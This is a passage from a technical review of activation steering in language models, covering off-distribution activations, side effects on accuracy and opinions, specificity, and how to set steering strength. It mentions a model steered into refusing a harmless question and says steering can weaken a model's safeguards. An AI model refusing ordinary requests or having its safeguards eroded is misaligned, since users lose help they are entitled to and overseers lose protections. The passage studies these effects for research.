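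Luo, Feng and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) by moving steered activations back towards the normal range. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion natural activations from Llama models. To correct a steered activation, they mixed it with random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise, which pulled the activation towards those the model was trained on. On Llama 8B, the corrected text was more fluent for the same amount of the intended concept. In one comparison, text steered towards an "evil" persona at α = 3 with the correction was as fluent as text steered at α = 2 without it. Merely weakening the steering would also have reduced the concept, so at least some of the damage seems to come from the activations being off-distribution.

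Luo and colleagues also used Fréchet distance to measure how realistic sets of activations were. It compares their averages and covariances (how their numbers vary together). Two samples of natural activations from Llama 8B were 2.60 apart, while a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were 6.91 from natural ones. This supports the earlier finding that reconstruction alone shifts activations. However, a low Fréchet distance does not prove that activations are natural. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated random activations with the same average and covariance as natural ones, which should make the Fréchet distance close to zero. The models still processed them differently. At many layers the artificial activations shrank while natural ones grew, and at the best layer this difference alone separated the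 two with a score of at least 0.965, where guessing gives 0.5.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that the models processed artificial activations more like natural ones as the activations passed through more layers, which gives less reason to worry. Natural activations appear to occupy separate regions, or basins, and later layers pull nearby activations into them. This would explain why models often still write coherently after moderate steering. It also offers another explanation of how steering works, in which a vector succeeds by moving an activation from one basin to another and fails if it moves it too little or too far.

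In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and from helpful answers fell into different basins. Pushing the activation of only the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations of the following tokens stayed in that basin without further steering. In another experiment, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Compared with the best fixed strength, choosing the strength for each token so that its activation landed in the Chinese basin lowered the share of non-Chinese predictions from 11.2% to 10.6%, and from 8.2% to 6.6% on text from a different source. The improvement supports the account but is small, since the best possible choice of strength for each token would have reached about 4% on both.

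## What strong steering costs and what it changes beyond the intended concept

An activation's distance from natural ones matters in practice only if it changes what the model writes. Researchers have measured two kinds of change. A strongly steered model can get worse at tasks unrelated to the concept, such as answering exam questions or summarising an article. Steering can also alter behaviour that the concept does not obviously involve. For instance, a model steered on abortion may give different answers about immigration. Lowering the strength usually restores the model's general ability, but changes in other behaviours can remain even at strengths that do not lower its test scores.

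### A shared safe range for 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports one of the earliest systematic measurements of steering's side effects, made on Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose 29 sparse autoencoder features out of millions, mostly ones related to social bias and politics. They added each feature to the residual stream at nine strengths between −20 and 20, then tested the model on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research.

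For all 29 features, MMLU accuracy was highest at strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. PubMedQA accuracy followed a similar pattern. Anthropic called this range the "sweet spot" and had not expected every feature to share it. A shared range would make sense if the loss of accuracy depended much more on the size of the push than on its direction. The limits are rough because the researchers tested only nine strengths and estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question.

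*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives examples of a model's output at increasing steering strengths. The researchers steered a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" while the model completed a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, some endings used "he" and some used "she". At strength 5, the model wrote "she answered politely" and added a comment about nursing being a mostly female profession. At strength 12, it wrote about the shortage of men in primary school teaching instead of the nurse.

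### Losses when the model writes out its answers

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, compared steering a model towards a behaviour with asking for that behaviour in the prompt. They steered with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a plain description of a behaviour, it generates examples with and without it, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets the strength of each one. They tested 14 behaviours, including being funny, concise, empathetic and technical, on two Llama models. For each behaviour, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, writing out their reasoning before each answer. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the reasoning out of 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

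| | No intervention | Prompt | Auto Steer | Prompt and Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Behaviour | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy on exam questions by 18 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. Prompting didn't lower accuracy, but it changed behaviour little, especially in the larger model. In the smaller model, adding the prompt to Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than Auto Steer alone, and also higher accuracy. At least part of the loss must therefore come from how Auto Steer produces the behaviour, rather than from the model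 being funnier or more emotional.

The effects differed greatly between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Exam answers are already formal and analytical, so steering towards those qualities changed little. Steering the smaller model to be humorous cut its accuracy to 32%, and steering it to be "educational and accessible" cut accuracy from 66% to 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Some of these losses may reflect missing answers, because Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it did not mark a final choice in the required format. Most such responses were incoherent.

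Coherence and accuracy both fell, but the correlation between them across individual answers was only about 0.3. About a third of the least coherent responses were correct, and some fluent ones were wrong. A coherence score is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answers. The experiment used only the strengths that Auto Steer selected, so it does not show how much accuracy weaker steering would have preserved.

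Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the steering strength from 1 to 20 for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours ranged from formatting habits to personality traits and impressions of famous scientists. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 0 to 100. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that were prompted instead. These averages depend on the mix of strengths in the trials, so they show little about the effect of any particular strength. Coherence and relevance fell steadily as the strength rose, while the intended trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined.

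How well steering worked also depended on what the behaviour required. It produced slightly more of the intended behaviour than prompting did for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9), but far less for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model writes but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Marie Curie's life, that the model is not already using to answer the question. They also found that vectors built from more examples tolerated higher strengths before quality collapsed, at least for the vegan persona whose results they show. Some of the damage at high strength may therefore come from accidental differences between the example texts, which a larger sample averages out.

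### False statements and repetition in summaries

Researchers can check a steered model's summary against the source text to see whether steering makes the model contradict it. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers computed each difference-of-means vector from about 50 to 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as sentiment or readability. They then multiplied each vector by strengths from −5 to 5 without first normalising its length.

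They describe two stages of damage. First the model invents facts that suit the steering direction, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with that direction. In one example, a small Llama model summarised a news article about Finnair's flights over Ukraine around the time that flight MH17 was shot down there. The unsteered summary included people's criticism of the airline on social media. With steering toward positive sentiment at strength 1.5, the summary opened with the claim that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

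Braun and colleagues had people check 25 summaries at each setting for such errors. For the smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, 4 of the unsteered summaries contradicted the article. Steering sentiment raised this to 10 at strength −1.5 and 9 at 1.5, while steering readability raised it to 7 and 5 at the same strengths. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering sentiment raised the count from 1 to 3 and 4. The samples are small, but the difference between sentiment and readability is plausible, because a summary can be simplified by changing only its words, but making bad news sound cheerful requires changing the content.

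For readability steering, a language model also scored 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. Positive strengths push towards simpler text.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
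| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Raising the steering strength above 0.5 made the summaries no simpler, and fluency was 30 points lower at 1.5 than at 0.5. Contrary to what the two-stage description suggests, the scores do not show false statements appearing before fluency declines. Between 1 and 1.5, fluency fell three times as far as faithfulness. The two-stage order may therefore hold for sentiment and other properties that involve content, but not for style.

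### Abrupt failure and the cost at equal effect

Gradual curves like these can give a false sense of safety, because some behaviours fail abruptly. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to write longer or shorter reasoning. Steering towards longer answers lengthened them gradually until the model no longer finished and ran to the length limit. Steering towards shorter answers reduced their length by only 12–30%, depending on the model. Slightly stronger steering made the model end its reply immediately and write nothing.

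These failures began at very different strengths in different models. Qwen 2.5 7B had almost none up to ±40 and Gemma 2 9B had almost none up to ±200, while Llama 3.1 8B was reliable only from about −6 to 8 and Mistral 7B only from −4 to 4. Much of the difference reflects the size of the models' own activations, whose average length is about 10 in Llama and Mistral, 267 in Qwen and 403 in Gemma.

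The main purpose of the experiment was to find out whether steering does more damage to compressed models. Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which introduces small errors throughout. Comparing a compressed and an uncompressed model at the same strength would be unfair if one responded more strongly than the other. Bhandari and Wade instead found the strength at which each reached a set share of the largest change in sentiment, usually half, and measured the cost there:

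cost = accuracy without steering − accuracy at that strength

The accuracy test used 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions that the model solves in writing. In the uncompressed models, steering sentiment lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points. That drop was 1.0 point smaller with eight-bit compression (90% confidence interval for the change, −2.6 to 0.7) and 1.7 points smaller with four-bit compression (−6.7 to 3.3). Neither estimate suggests that compression makes the drop larger, though the four-bit estimate is too uncertain to rule that out. Compression alone greatly reduced one model's accuracy. Before any steering, four-bit Mistral solved 36.5% of the problems, compared with 54.5% for the uncompressed version, so anyone who tested only the steered, compressed model could have blamed steering for most of that loss.

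A loss of 2 to 5 points is far below what Sprejer and colleagues measured, and the choice of strength probably explains much of the gap. Bhandari and Wade deliberately stopped at a partial effect, moving from half the maximum to 40% or 30% if the loss exceeded 10 points. Their results show that a moderate change in sentiment can come with little loss, but not how large the loss is at the full effect. For reasoning length, their original procedure often picked strengths at the edge of collapse. The average loss there was 8 points if the neighbouring strengths had failure rates below 5%, and 53 points if a neighbouring strength had a failure rate of 30% or more.

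### What multiple-choice tests and free text each detect

Bhandari and Wade planned to use MMLU as their main test of ability but abandoned it after a check. In the usual version, the model reads a question with its answer options, and the researcher looks at which option's letter is most probable as the next token, so the model writes nothing. Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token position, so the vector acted once, after the model had processed most of the question. MMLU accuracy stayed flat over the whole range of strengths. When they steered every position instead, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

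A model receives much more steering when it writes an answer than when it picks a multiple-choice option. Even if the vector acts only on the latest token, it acts again for each new one, and its early effects carry over into later text. A model can keep its MMLU score at a strength that ruins its written answers. Scores did fall in Anthropic's multiple-choice tests, but those tests steered the entire prompt, including the question. A report that steering left benchmark scores intact means little unless it also says which positions were steered and whether the model had to write.

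Free text can show invented facts, repetition and drift from the question that a single-letter answer cannot, but it is harder to score. Researchers often use perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Fluent text usually has lower perplexity than nonsense, but so does a word repeated many times. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) found that perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6 as steering strength increased tenfold in the instruction-trained Gemma 3 1B. The drop would normally indicate more fluent text, but the model was repeating words such as "contentment".

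Multiple-choice questions reveal small changes better than essays do. If steering raises the chance of one opinion from 30% to 40%, a person reading a few essays will probably miss it, but the difference will show up over several hundred multiple-choice answers. Anthropic found its unexpected effects this way.

### Changes in other opinions within the safe range

Anthropic found that steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to accuracy, so it looked for changes in bias and political opinion within that range. Increasing the strength of the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not especially active on text about age. The label suggests that strengthening the feature should, if anything, reduce gender bias. Anthropic's explanation is that software had labelled the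 features by the texts that activate them, and a feature's effect on the output need not match those texts.

Raising a feature for opposition to abortion from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as intended, but it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature for the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers increased that share by only 3.9 points. Someone looking for the model's representation of attitudes to immigration would therefore choose the abortion feature if they picked the one with the largest effect.

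These changes occurred at strengths too low to damage accuracy, so the limit of 5 did not prevent them. A tighter limit would probably have reduced the shift in immigration answers, but it would have reduced the shift in abortion answers too.

The concept itself may still cause the change in immigration answers. People who oppose abortion are more likely than others to want less immigration, and a model trained on their writing could well have learned the association. In that case the feature represents something broader than its label, perhaps a conservative outlook, and the change is a real finding about the feature. Prompting results give this reading some support. Durmus reports that the model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when researchers told it that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time when they told it that it generally opposed abortion. Since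 prompts produce natural activations, the link between the two subjects cannot be purely an artefact of steering.

But one of the prompts fits this explanation badly. When the researchers told the model that it strongly supported abortion rights, it chose anti-immigration answers 41% of the time, far more often than with the milder version. If the model had simply inferred a left-wing outlook, it should have chosen them less often. Forceful instructions about one subject may change answers about another for reasons that have little to do with ideology, and steering may do the same.

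Other researchers have looked for side effects across a much wider range of behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models and measured the results on 17 datasets. Some of the methods add a vector, while others remove a direction from the activations. For each intervention, the researchers compared the model's scores before and after on every subject that they were not trying to change:

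side effect = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

Squaring the differences prevents a rise on one dataset from cancelling a fall on another. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Scores changed most for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation, and for moral and political judgements. These changes exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and were around 5% in the other two models. Researchers who test a steered model only on reasoning benchmarks are therefore testing the ability that steering is least likely to disturb.

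Some of these changes are very hard to attribute to the intended concept. Steering models to contradict the supplied text less made Gemma 2 2B's political answers more left-wing and Llama 3.1 8B's more right-wing. If greater faithfulness to a text affected political answers, it should have shifted them in the same direction in both models. More likely, each vector included some political content by accident.

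An average can also make a misdirected intervention look successful. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes. Aggregate scores hid this difference. A proposed but unconfirmed explanation is that fine-tuning crowds activations into a narrower set of directions, so that a vector for one behaviour overlaps with those for others.

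### Three kinds of specificity

"Side effect" covers everything from bad grammar to a changed opinion, and a method can avoid some side effects while causing others. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use "specificity" for the extent to which steering changes only the intended property, and propose testing it in three ways:

- General specificity means that the model remains fluent and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.
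- Control specificity means that closely related behaviours which ought to stay the same do so.
- Robust specificity means that those related behaviours also survive unfamiliar or misleading inputs.

Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks for general, control and robust specificity. Most tested only general specificity or none of the three, two addressed control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

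Goyal and Daumé's experiments show why the distinction matters. Language models sometimes ignore a passage in the prompt if it contradicts what they learned in training, so they steered four models towards following such passages. For example, if a passage states that Duke won the 1994 American college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won, the steering is meant to make the model answer "Duke". To test control specificity, they asked the questions without any passage, so the model had to rely on memory. To test robust specificity, they supplied a related but irrelevant passage, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996, and checked whether the model still answered "Arkansas".

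The table gives accuracy before and after steering with a difference-of-means vector.

| Model | Follows the altered passage | MMLU | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 55% → 62% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 62% → 60% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 49% → 44% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 29% → 24% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

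Steering had the intended effect in every model and did little harm to general knowledge or memory. But when given an irrelevant passage, three of the four models almost never gave the right answer. Four other steering methods produced the same pattern, with losses of 10 to 25 points across all methods and models. One of them also severely lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU and mathematics scores, while the rest mostly preserved general ability.

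Goyal and Daumé built the vector by contrasting answers taken from the passage with answers from memory, so it could simply represent copying from whatever text is present. Copying gives the desired answer when the passage is relevant and "Kentucky" when it isn't. Adding training examples with no passage, which the model answered from memory, did not solve the problem, perhaps because none of them contained a passage that the model should ignore.

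Excessive strength is probably not the cause. Goyal and Daumé used separate validation questions to choose a strength for each model that balanced the intended effect against the related behaviour. They also steered at only one token position, a mild intervention that may partly explain why the benchmark scores held up. The same gap between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs affects safety, since steering for an unrelated or even helpful purpose can weaken a model's safeguards.

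### Effects that appear or grow at higher strengths

In other experiments, unrelated properties changed only once the output began to break down. Braun and colleagues measured topic, readability and sentiment in every set of summaries, whichever one they steered. When they steered sentiment, for example, topic and readability barely changed until the strength passed 2 in either direction. Beyond that, all the measurements changed unpredictably because the text was deteriorating.

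The one exception at lower strengths was that steering towards toxic language also made the summaries more negative, although steering towards negative sentiment did not make them more toxic. This is because toxic text is nearly always negative, while most negative text is not toxic.

The tasks differ, which may explain why these findings appear to conflict with Anthropic's. A summary has to follow its article, which leaves the model little freedom to change the subject or express a new opinion. Questions about immigration have no source text, and a forced choice can reveal a slight change in preference. For sentiment and readability, Braun and colleagues also built their vectors from pairs of texts on the same topic, which should have kept some unrelated content out. The stable scores are good evidence about the few properties measured in summaries, but only weak evidence about other properties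 and tasks.

Jeong found an effect with a clearer threshold. He steered models with at most 3 billion parameters towards emotions such as calm, hostility and desperation, adding the vector at every layer. When each added vector was at least 3% as long as the residual stream (a strength of 0.03), two versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B began to insert Chinese words into English text. Steering towards desperation produced a word for having searched, hostility a word meaning "invade", and happiness a phrase meaning "finally arrived".

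The words fit the emotions but are not translations of their names. Jeong interprets this as evidence that the vectors represent the experience of an emotion more than its label, but a handful of words from one model family is weak evidence for that. A simpler interpretation is that Qwen uses partly the same directions for English and Chinese, so a vector that makes hostile words more likely does so in both languages.

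That would explain which Chinese words appeared, but not why the model switched from English. The emotion vectors came from English text, and nothing about hostility requires a change of language. The model's output was also deteriorating, with perplexity rising 12-fold in one version and 24-fold in the other between strengths of 0.005 and 0.05. Qwen's training included a lot of Chinese, and any large enough disturbance may make it switch languages, with the emotion determining only what it writes afterward. Steering equally hard in a random direction would help separate the two explanations.

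Siu and colleagues tested whether limiting the overall disturbance reduces side effects. In their standard procedure, they ran each candidate intervention on ordinary instructions and discarded those that changed the next-token probabilities too much. Without this filter, steering was at least as effective at changing how often models gave false or harmful answers, but the side effects, including the swings in political opinion, grew in most cases and often more than doubled. The filter did not eliminate side effects, since the shifts of 5% to more than 10% in social behaviour and moral and political judgement came from interventions that had passed it.

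## Measuring steering strength and finding a usable range

A concentration of 1 μM means the same thing in every laboratory, but the effect of adding αv at a steering strength of α = 8 depends on the length of v and the length of the activation it is added to. A strength that suits one model may therefore be too weak or far too strong in another.

### Why the same α can be a large or a small push

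The length of v depends on how researchers make it. A difference-of-means vector is as long as the distance between the two averages. Researchers also commonly train a linear classifier to tell activations with the concept from activations without it, and use the classifier's weights as v. The length of this vector depends on how the classifier fits its data, and has no simple connection to the distance between the two groups. If researchers scale v to length one, α is the length of the vector they add to the activations.

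Activations differ in length too. Because later layers normalise their input, what matters most is how far the push turns the activation. A push at right angles turns it by an angle θ, where:

tan θ = length of the push / length of the activation

If the push has length 8 and the activation has length 16, θ is about 27°. If the activation has length 160, the same push turns it by only about 3°. A push at some other angle turns the activation by a different amount, and a push in the same direction as the activation doesn't turn it at all, so the ratio of lengths gives only a rough estimate of the angle.

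*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) used unit-length vectors to change the tense of verbs and their aspect, such as whether an action is finished or still going on. Llama 3.1 8B needed an α between 5 and 25, and Qwen 2.5 7B needed one between 100 and 250. Dividing these ranges by Bhandari and Wade's average activation lengths, about 10 for Llama and 267 for Qwen, gives roughly 0.5 to 2.5 and 0.4 to 0.9 times the length of an activation. The conversion is rough because activation length varies from layer to layer, but the converted ranges overlap.

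In both models, the best α also tended to rise with depth, as did the length of the activations. Klerings and colleagues suggest that longer activations take stronger steering to overwrite. They also found that the component representing the sentence's original tense grew with depth, so the vector had to counteract a larger component in later layers.

The α needed for a given effect depends on the choice of vector. Suppose that two models behave identically, but every activation at the steered layer is ten times as long in the second. Its difference-of-means vectors are also ten times as long, so the same α has the same effect in both. With unit-length vectors, the second model needs ten times the α. With classifier weights, it needs about a hundred times the α, because weights a tenth as long now give the same predictions and the vector added to the activations has to be ten times as long.

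The next table expresses one push in four different units. It assumes that a sparse autoencoder feature has a vector of length 4, that the feature's largest natural contribution to the activation also has length 4, and that the activation has length 16.

| Unit | Value for a push of length 8 | What the value leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw α | 2 | The lengths of the vector and the activation |
| α with a unit-length vector | 8 | The length of the activation |
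| Fraction of the activation's length | 0.5 | How strongly the concept normally appears |
| Multiple of the feature's largest natural activation | 2 | The size of the rest of the activation |

For a difference-of-means vector, the natural comparison is the gap between texts with and without the concept. If the vector hasn't been rescaled, raw α is already in units of that gap. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, show what can go wrong without a relative unit. They steered models towards the correct category of disease while the models wrote diagnoses for 1,624 hospital discharge notes. The typical gap between categories was 18.1 in Qwen3 8B and 666.6 in Gemma 3 4B. A push long enough to steer Qwen was about 0.02 of the gap in Gemma, where it changed 13 answers, compared with 12 for a random vector.

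Anyone who stopped there could have concluded that Gemma did not use the concept. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues raised the push to 0.55 of Gemma's own gap, it changed 118 answers and the share of correct diagnoses rose by 1.2 percentage points. That gain could still be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the push was clearly strong enough to change answers. They recommend reporting how many outputs changed, so that readers can distinguish a vector with no useful effect from a push too weak to test it.

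None of these units accounts for how many times a researcher adds the vector. In one of Klerings and colleagues' examples, Llama was supposed to repeat "It is snowing." Steering towards the past just before the verb produced "It was snowing", but steering throughout the reply produced "It was a day". The dose consists of the vector's strength at each addition and the layers and token positions where it is added. Even when all of these are matched, a vector's EC50 can differ between settings.

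### The Eiffel Tower experiment

In 2024 Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, because researchers were holding one of its sparse autoencoder features at a high value. Experimenters later tried to make an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bring up the Eiffel Tower in the same way, and measured how strong the steering had to be. They used a feature from layer 15 of 32. In this model the norm of an activation is roughly equal to its layer number, so activations at that layer have a norm of about 15.

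Anthropic steered Claude at strengths between 5 and 10 times the largest value a feature reached on ordinary text. The Eiffel Tower feature's largest value in Llama was 4.77, so the same range would be roughly 24 to 48, or 1.6 to 3.2 times the length of a typical activation. Llama wrote gibberish at almost any strength above 20. The best strength was about half that length, or about twice the feature's largest natural value. It is unclear why Claude could be steered so much more strongly, since Anthropic has not published the details of the model.

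The experimenters tried a range of strengths on 50 prompts. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on references to the tower, instruction following and fluency. Weak steering changed almost nothing. When the steering strength was around half the activation's length, references to the tower appeared and the other two scores dropped rather abruptly. At higher strengths the references disappeared again, and the steered model printed the letter E over and over.

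The usable range also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and broke down at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

The choice of score partly determined which strength counted as best. A plain average of the three scores would have selected no steering at all, because an unsteered model scores nearly full marks for fluency and following instructions. The experimenters used the harmonic mean instead:

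harmonic mean = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. On 400 further prompts, answers at the selected strength averaged 1.03 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean, calculated for each answer and then averaged, was 0.44. Telling the model to mention the tower, instead of steering it, gave 1.67.

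Some of the damage came from how the experimenters generated text. Making the model's word choice less random and penalising repeated words improved fluency without reducing references to the tower. Holding the feature at a fixed value, as Anthropic had done, produced more references than adding to its existing value. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features at once brought little further improvement, possibly because they represented much the same thing.

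### Success and failure in 1.42 million outputs

One feature in one model is weak evidence of how wide the usable range normally is. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the range for 150 concepts on three small models: Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Fifty concerned surface form, such as using emojis or writing exactly three bullet points. Another 50 concerned how an answer proceeds, such as including a warning or asking a clarifying question, and the last 50 were personas, topics and overall styles.

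For each concept, the researchers generated 50 texts that contained the concept and 50 that did not, and used them to make a difference-of-means vector and a classifier vector. They applied the difference-of-means vector at 45 strengths and the classifier vector at 18, on the same 50 everyday instructions. This comes to about 1.42 million outputs across all concepts and models.

GPT-5-nano sorted the outputs into three classes. An output was understeered if it followed the instruction but didn't include the concept, successful if it followed the instruction and included the concept, and oversteered if it no longer answered coherently. For example, if the instruction is to explain machine learning and the concept is emojis, an explanation with an emoji is successful and a row of emojis is oversteered. Human annotators checked 600 outputs and mostly agreed with the labels (Cohen's κ, which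 corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83). The analysis left out instruction-concept pairs for which the unsteered model already succeeded.

In every model and with both kinds of vector, raising the strength reduced the share of understeered outputs and increased the share of oversteered ones. The success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all the strengths tested, it was between 11% and 23%:

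| Model | Vector | All concepts | Surface form | Way of answering | Persona, topic or style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference of means | 19% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Classifier | 11% | 7% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 22% | 12% | 30% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 23% | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 16% | 9% | 21% | 20% |
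| Llama 3.2 3B | Classifier | 18% | 10% | 25% | 22% |

These percentages show that a strength picked at random from the tested range would usually fail. They do not give the chance of success at a well-chosen strength, because a vector that worked perfectly at 9 of the 45 strengths and failed at the other 36 would score only 20%. The averages also depend on which strengths the researchers included, so small differences between the two kinds of vector mean little.

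Surface form was the hardest to steer in all six rows. Fan and colleagues suggest that a single direction captures such properties less well than more abstract ones. Some of the concepts also seem badly suited to the method. For example, an answer with exactly three bullet points requires the model to stop after the third, and adding the same vector at every token doesn't help it count.

The successful strengths varied much more between concepts than between instructions. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered over a small increase in α, while others had a broad range in between. On Qwen and Gemma, classifier vectors needed about 20 times the α of difference-of-means vectors for a similar effect. On Llama, classifier vectors worked at less than a twentieth of the α they needed on the other two models. Shorter activations in Llama could explain this, since classifier weights grow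 as activations shrink, but the experiment did not test this.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Finding the usable range by trial is slow because each trial requires generating and judging a complete answer. Fan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier, SteerBoost, to predict the outcome from the start of the answer. The steered model writes the first six tokens. The same tokens then go through the model again without steering, so any difference between the two sets of activations comes from the steering vector.

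SteerBoost compares the activations at four of those tokens and at seven layers, from the steered layer to 15 layers further on. If h is the unsteered activation and ĥ the steered one, the main measurements are:

- the distance between them, ‖ĥ − h‖
- how closely their directions agree, cos(ĥ, h)
- how closely the steered activation points along the vector, cos(ĥ, v)
- how closely the change points along the vector, cos(ĥ − h, v)

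SteerBoost also uses how these measurements change from token to token, the length of v, and the value of α. A large set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, converts all these inputs into a probability for each of the three outcomes.

The two measurements that involve v contributed most to the predictions. At the steered layer, the change is αv, so it points along v. In later layers the change can turn away from v, and its direction was more informative than its size. For difference-of-means vectors, more than three-quarters of the predictive contribution came from the first two tokens.

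Fan and colleagues report accuracy as macro-F1. For each outcome, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of predictions of that outcome that were correct and the share of its true cases that the classifier identified. Macro-F1 averages the three outcomes equally, so a classifier cannot score well by always predicting the most common one. Macro-F1 for difference-of-means vectors was about 0.80 on new instructions with familiar concepts and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 concepts absent from SteerBoost's training data. For classifier vectors, it was 0.68 to 0.74 on the new instructions and 0.65 to 0.69 on the new concepts.

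Using only the vector's length and α gave scores between 0.52 and 0.64 for difference-of-means vectors on unseen concepts. The activations therefore add information, though part of the score reflects only that strong steering tends to oversteer.

SteerBoost recognised 87–93% of oversteered outputs but only 68–77% of understeered ones. Its most common error was labelling successes as understeered, which it did for 20–37% of them. A researcher who increased α whenever SteerBoost predicted understeering would therefore often increase a value that already worked.

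Fan and colleagues used the predicted probabilities differently, to decide which strengths to try first. For each instruction and concept, they ranked all the strengths by their predicted chance of success and generated full answers in that order until the judge accepted one. With up to 20 attempts, this SteerBoost search succeeded in about 98% as many cases as trying every strength, and generated about 11% as many tokens. Starting at the weakest strength and increasing it until the judge accepted an answer took about two and a half times as many tokens as the SteerBoost search.

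The slower search has one advantage for experiments because it finds the weakest strength that works. Both searches choose a strength after seeing the answer it produced, which suits someone who needs one good answer. But a researcher who wants to know what a vector does should test the chosen strength on new prompts, since some outputs may pass by luck in 20 attempts. SteerBoost learned from labels on finished text, so it predicts whether the output will look right, and an activation can make the output look right through a hidden pathway.

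The method still requires considerable preparation. Producing the labelled outputs took about a day and a half on 15 graphics processors for each combination of model and vector type. Fan and colleagues also trained a version without α and the vector's length on one type of vector and tested it on the other. It retained some accuracy, but they tried this only on Qwen, and all three models in the study are small.

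### Setting the strength by the range of natural activations

A researcher can calculate the steering strength for each activation instead of searching for it. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pushes each activation as far as possible while keeping it within the range of activations that naturally accompany the behaviour.

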